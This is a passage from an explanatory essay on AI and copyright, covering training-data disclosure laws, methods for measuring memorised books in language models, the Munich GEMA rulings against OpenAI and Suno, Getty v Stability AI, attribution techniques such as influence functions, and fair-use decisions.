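Other copyright holders have learned what developers used by searching the data. In November 2024, lawyers for the New York Times and the Daily News spent more than 150 hours searching OpenAI's training data on computers OpenAI provided. A year earlier, the journalist Alex Reisner had published an index that let authors search for their names in Books3, a collection of more than 180,000 pirated books that several developers had used. Leaks are sometimes harder to interpret. A leaked spreadsheet naming thousands of artists became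 evidence in a lawsuit against Midjourney, but a list of styles that a company wants its model to imitate doesn't prove whose pictures the company used.

A claim may fail without such evidence. Like Company, a Hungarian publisher, sued Google for allegedly training its Gemini models on the publisher's news articles, and the Hungarian court referred the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). In November 2026 Maciej Szpunar, an Advocate General who advises the CJEU, recommended that it decline to answer the questions about training. He had two reasons, according to the CJEU's Spanish-language press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026). There was no evidence that Google had used the articles in training, and training is not an "online use" of a press publication, the kind of use the publisher's right covers. The second reason is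 a point of law, so disclosure would not have changed it.

Two recent laws require AI developers to disclose some information about their training data. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models have had to publish a summary of this data since August 2025, although they have until August 2027 for models that were already on the market then. In the official template, they name the main public datasets they used and the websites from which they took the most text, normally the top 10% of domains. They can describe licensed data in much more general terms. California's law took effect in January 2026 and covers generative AI systems released since 2022. It requires a high-level summary that includes the sources or owners of the datasets, whether the datasets contain copyrighted material, and whether the developer bought or licensed them.

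Neither law requires a list of individual works. A novelist might learn from a summary that a developer had scraped a particular website, but not whether it had taken her book. The laws do give her a better idea of whom to sue. The Transparency Index found that most companies had previously disclosed very little about their data.

A copyright holder who wants to know whether a model was trained on her work will find much better evidence in the developer's files than in the model. Techniques for guessing from a model's outputs whether a text was in its training data are called membership inference. In 2024 Michael Duan and colleagues found that, on large language models, these techniques did barely better than random guessing in most settings. Being able to interpret the weights might help, but a text that appeared only once among trillions of words of training data may leave no trace that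 anyone could recognise.

There is good evidence that developers' secrecy hides what they used, since disclosure led to a $1.5 billion settlement in the Bartz case. The claim that the inscrutability of neural networks also hides it is speculative, and hardly matters as long as courts can order companies to open their files.

### Measuring how much of a book is in a model

Authors' lawyers tend to describe models as collections of copied books, while developers' lawyers tend to say that models contain only statistical patterns. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues tested these claims on 200 books and 14 models with public weights in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025).

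Their measure is the probability that a model will reproduce a passage exactly. They give the model a piece of text from a book and look at the 50 tokens that come next. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token it could write. If $p_i$ is the probability it gives to the correct $i$th token when all the earlier ones are correct, the probability of the whole passage is

$$p = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_{50}$$

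To reproduce a 50-token passage reliably, a model has to assign a probability very close to 1 to each correct token. If it assigns each one 0.99, it will reproduce the passage about 61% of the time ($0.99^{50}$). At 0.9, the figure falls to about 0.5%.

Even a 0.5% chance of producing the passage is strong evidence of memorisation. If ten tokens were equally plausible at each position, a model that had never seen the passage would have a 1 in $10^{50}$ chance of writing it. Researchers can use the measure to detect such partly hidden copies without running the same prompt hundreds of times. It can mislead if the passage is highly predictable, such as a list of the months.

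Cooper and colleagues ran more than 3,000 experiments and found that most of the models had not memorised most of the books, either in whole or in part. One exception was Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, which had memorised all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and would write out almost the whole book when given its first few words. In an early version of the study, Llama 3.1 70B had at least an even chance of reproducing passages that made up 42% of the Harry Potter book, but only 0.13% of *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, who was suing Meta at the time.

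Both sides' general claims are wrong, and the question has to be answered separately for each book and each model. This complicates matters for authors who want to sue as a group, because a finding about one member's novel may be weak evidence about another's.

Like Morris and colleagues' measure, this one needs only a model's output probabilities, though companies that keep their weights private often withhold these probabilities too. Researchers have since extracted large parts of some books from commercial models as well. Failing to extract a book is weaker evidence than succeeding, because another prompt might bring it out. A developer trying to show that a model does not contain a book would therefore gain more from readable weights than an author trying to show that it does.

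### Two courts and two answers

In two rulings a week apart in November 2025, a Munich court found that a model's weights can hold a copy of a protected work, and a London court found that they cannot.

The Munich case concerned the lyrics of nine German songs. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters in Germany, showed that ChatGPT reproduced the lyrics in response to simple prompts. Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI did not dispute training on the lyrics. The court reasoned that the outputs were too close to the originals to be a coincidence, so the lyrics had to be in the model. EU law gives authors control over reproduction "in any form", and the court took this to include probabilities spread across many weights.

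OpenAI relied on an exception for text and data mining, which lets people copy works to analyse them. The court held that memorising lyrics goes beyond analysis. Open Future's *GEMA v OpenAI* (2025) points out that the judgment still allows developers to use the exception for training that doesn't lead to memorisation, contrary to what some commentators had said. The ruling was open to appeal.

In London, the picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK, and it also dropped its claim about outputs. It still argued that the model itself was an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the country. The judge accepted that an infringing copy could be intangible, but held that it must contain, or have once contained, a copy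 of the work. Training on Getty's photographs had changed Stable Diffusion's weights, but the weights had never stored the photographs.

The two rulings conflict less than they seem to. Getty argued that it was enough for Stability to have copied its photographs in making the model, and did not claim that the weights contained them. GEMA had evidence that ChatGPT reproduced lyrics nearly word for word. Image models can sometimes reproduce their training data too. In 2023 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues prompted Stable Diffusion with the captions of 350,000 heavily repeated training images and recovered about 100 of the images almost exactly. If Getty had relied on similar evidence for its own pictures, the judge would have faced a question much closer to the one in Munich.

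Getty appealed, and according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*, the Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in November 2026.

### Six songs and up to 176 attempts

The Munich court extended its reasoning to music in July 2026. GEMA had sued Suno, an American company whose model turns written prompts into songs, over six compositions that included "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young". The legal news site Conventus Law reports that GEMA gave the model only the lyrics, the title and a style, and left the melody, harmony and rhythm to Suno. GEMA repeated each prompt between 4 and 176 times, and some of the resulting songs had recognisably the same melodies as the originals.

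Suno replied that its weights held only learned patterns and could not store even 1% of the training data. The capacity argument is right about the data as a whole, and Morris and colleagues' estimates suggest the same for language models. However, GEMA claimed only that the model had stored six songs, and popular songs are likely to appear in the data many times. The court held that the melodies must have come from the model because lyrics do not determine a melody. It compared the weights to an MP3 file, which discards much of a recording but still contains the song.

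The court reached this conclusion by comparing the songs with the model's outputs, and refused to appoint an expert. It also rejected Suno's argument that complying with the AI Act justified its use of the music, because the training-data summary is meant to help authors enforce their rights and does not replace a licence. Suno can appeal.

The number of attempts raises a problem that reading the weights would not solve. If a model has a 0.5% chance of reproducing a passage each time, someone who tries 176 times has about a 60% chance of getting it at least once:

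$$1 - (1 - 0.005)^{176} \approx 0.6$$

Everyone could agree on these numbers and still disagree about whether the model contains a copy. The Munich court thought one matching output per song was enough, provided neither chance nor a leading prompt explained it. Lemley and Cooper expect US courts, which have not yet faced the question, to find a copy only if the work is straightforward to extract. They admit this result is unsatisfying as policy. A model's legal status could then change when someone invents a better way to extract text from it. Lemley has represented AI companies in several copyright cases, though he had no clients as of July 2026.

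Other scholars disagree about whether memorisation counts as copying. MediaLaws' *GEMA v OpenAI* contrasts A. Feder Cooper and James Grimmelmann, who treat a model's ability to regenerate a work as evidence that it contains something equivalent to a copy, with Larroyed, who rejects memorisation as a legal concept. Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright in Formaldehyde* argues that the first Munich ruling misread how machine learning works and mislabelled memorisation as reproduction. This objection is strongest for works that a model has learned from but cannot reproduce, and weaker for *Harry Potter*, which anyone with Llama 3.1 70B can generate almost in full.

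The evidence partly supports the claim that opacity makes it harder to tell whether a model contains a work. Suno could deny storing the songs because nobody could point to them in the weights, and someone who could read the weights might have settled that point sooner. But the Munich court decided both cases without anyone reading the weights, and Getty's case failed because of the meaning of "infringing copy".

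### Tracing an output to its sources

Authors can often prove infringement without knowing how a model produced an output, because a court can compare the output with their work. If the two are not similar, showing that the work influenced the output will usually not help, since copyright protects expression but not ideas or general style. In 2024 a US court dismissed a claim that every output of a model trained on the claimants' books was an infringing derivative work.

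A work's influence on a model matters more for deciding payment. If a company earns money from a model trained on millions of works, their authors may want shares of that money based on how much each work contributed to the model's output.

Whether a chatbot used a particular article is easy to investigate when it looks up web pages before answering, because the system can keep a record of the pages it retrieved. In the Like Company case, Szpunar concluded that such an answer can infringe a news publisher's rights, depending on whether the chatbot bypassed a barrier such as a paywall to reach the article and whether the answer repeats the article's wording so recognisably that users no longer need the original. Checking these points doesn't require interpreting the model's weights.

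There is no such record for something a model learned in training, so researchers have to reconstruct the connection. One method is to search the training data for words in the model's output. OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, finds long and unusual word sequences in an answer from one of the institute's OLMo models that also appear in the training data, and displays the documents containing them within seconds. It can do this because the institute publishes its training data, which runs to trillions of tokens.

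A match proves that the words were in the training data. If the sequence is long and distinctive, it is also good evidence that the model memorised it. But it doesn't prove that the model learned the words from the document the search returns, since the same sentence may appear in many others. The search also misses paraphrases and translations. OLMoTrace's developers warn users not to treat the documents as causes of the output. The same caution applies to Steerling-8B's system for finding similar passages.

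Influence functions, which the robotics researchers used to find harmful demonstrations, address the causal question more directly. They estimate how much the probability of an output $y$ would change if a training text $z$ counted slightly more in training:

$$\text{influence}(z, y) = \nabla \log p(y)^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla \log p(z)$$

Here $\nabla \log p(z)$ lists how the weights must move to make the training text more likely, and $\nabla \log p(y)$ lists the same for the output. $H^{-1}$ corrects for how strongly the rest of the training data holds the weights in place. Suppose a model has two weights. The training text pushes them by 3 and 1, and the output becomes more likely if they move by 2 and −1. Without the correction, the influence is $3 \times 2 + 1 \times (-1) = 5$, which is positive, so the text made the output more likely. A negative result would mean the text made the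 output less likely.

In a real model, $H$ would have more entries than any computer could store, so researchers must approximate it. In 2023 Roger Grosse and colleagues applied the method to models with up to 52 billion weights. They found that the influence on an output was usually spread over many training texts. In larger models, the most influential texts were often related to the output in theme rather than wording, so text matching would have missed them.

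These figures are still estimates. In 2022 Juhan Bae and colleagues found that for neural networks, influence functions often poorly predict the effect of removing a text and retraining the model. Retraining is the most direct test, but it is too expensive to do for every book in a large model's training data.

| Method | What it requires | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
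| Comparing the output with the work | The output and the work | That the output reproduces the work's expression | Whether the work had a subtler influence |
| Text matching | All the training data | That the same words appeared in training | Which document the model learned them from |
| Influence functions | The training data and the weights | Roughly how much a text raised an output's probability | Exactly what would happen without the text |
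| Retraining without the work | The training data and a new training run | What difference this work made | How to divide credit between works that overlap |

### What this means for paying authors

Perfect attribution would still leave a choice about how to share the money. Suppose only two cookbooks in the training data explain how to temper chocolate, and the model can answer a question about it. If the developer removes either book and retrains, the model can still learn the method from the other. By this test, neither book contributed anything, although the model could not have answered without at least one of them.

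The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, handles this by averaging a book's contribution over every order in which the developer could have added the books. Whichever of the two cookbooks is added first makes the difference, so each earns half the credit. Calculating this exactly requires a separate model for every possible combination of works. Three works need eight models and twenty need more than a million, so any real scheme would have to approximate it. The rule is also only one idea of fairness, and someone could reasonably prefer to pay authors by the length of their books or the time they spent writing them.

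Simpler schemes avoid the problem. The Bartz settlement set about the same sum for every book, however much Claude had learned from it. A flat payment is crude, but a company can calculate it from a list of files. In September 2025 the Swedish collecting society STIM launched a more ambitious licence for AI music companies, which uses attribution software to connect generated songs with the works behind them. Songwriters paid this way need to check the software's estimates, which they can't do if the company keeps its data and weights secret.

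Inscrutability matters more to this question than to the other two. A company with all its training files still can't say exactly which of them produced a given sentence. Readable weights would only partly solve this. They could show which features led to an output, but not whose texts created those features. Someone would also have to trace how each text changed the weights in training. The claim that opacity keeps authors from being paid fairly is therefore speculative. Nobody can measure each work's contribution precisely, but no case has shown that an author would have received more if someone could.

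### Whether training is lawful

Judges can know all the facts about a model and still disagree about whether the developer was allowed to train it. In 2025 two federal judges in California held that training language models on books was fair use, although one stressed that the authors had offered too little evidence of harm to the market for their books. A judge in Delaware rejected the same defence from Ross, a start-up that had trained a legal research tool on material from its competitor Westlaw. A federal appeals court has since ruled against Ross too. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that lawyers expect parties to test the court's reasoning in generative AI cases, although the court said Ross's case was not one.

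The Munich court also applied US law to Suno's training, which took place in the United States, and rejected fair use. It distinguished the California cases because the songs had reappeared in Suno's outputs. Facts about memorisation can therefore affect whether training is lawful. The court said that if developers cannot prevent memorisation with current technology, the European exception for text and data mining does not cover any training on protected works. Better interpretability might help developers prevent memorisation, but judges would still have to decide whether the exception should depend on preventing it.

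Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, takes the more permissive view that the exception generally allows developers to train language models on protected works. Szpunar cautions that some of the opinion's views on matters the case does not directly raise, including training, are provisional. The opinion does not bind the CJEU, whose judges had not yet ruled as of early December 2026.
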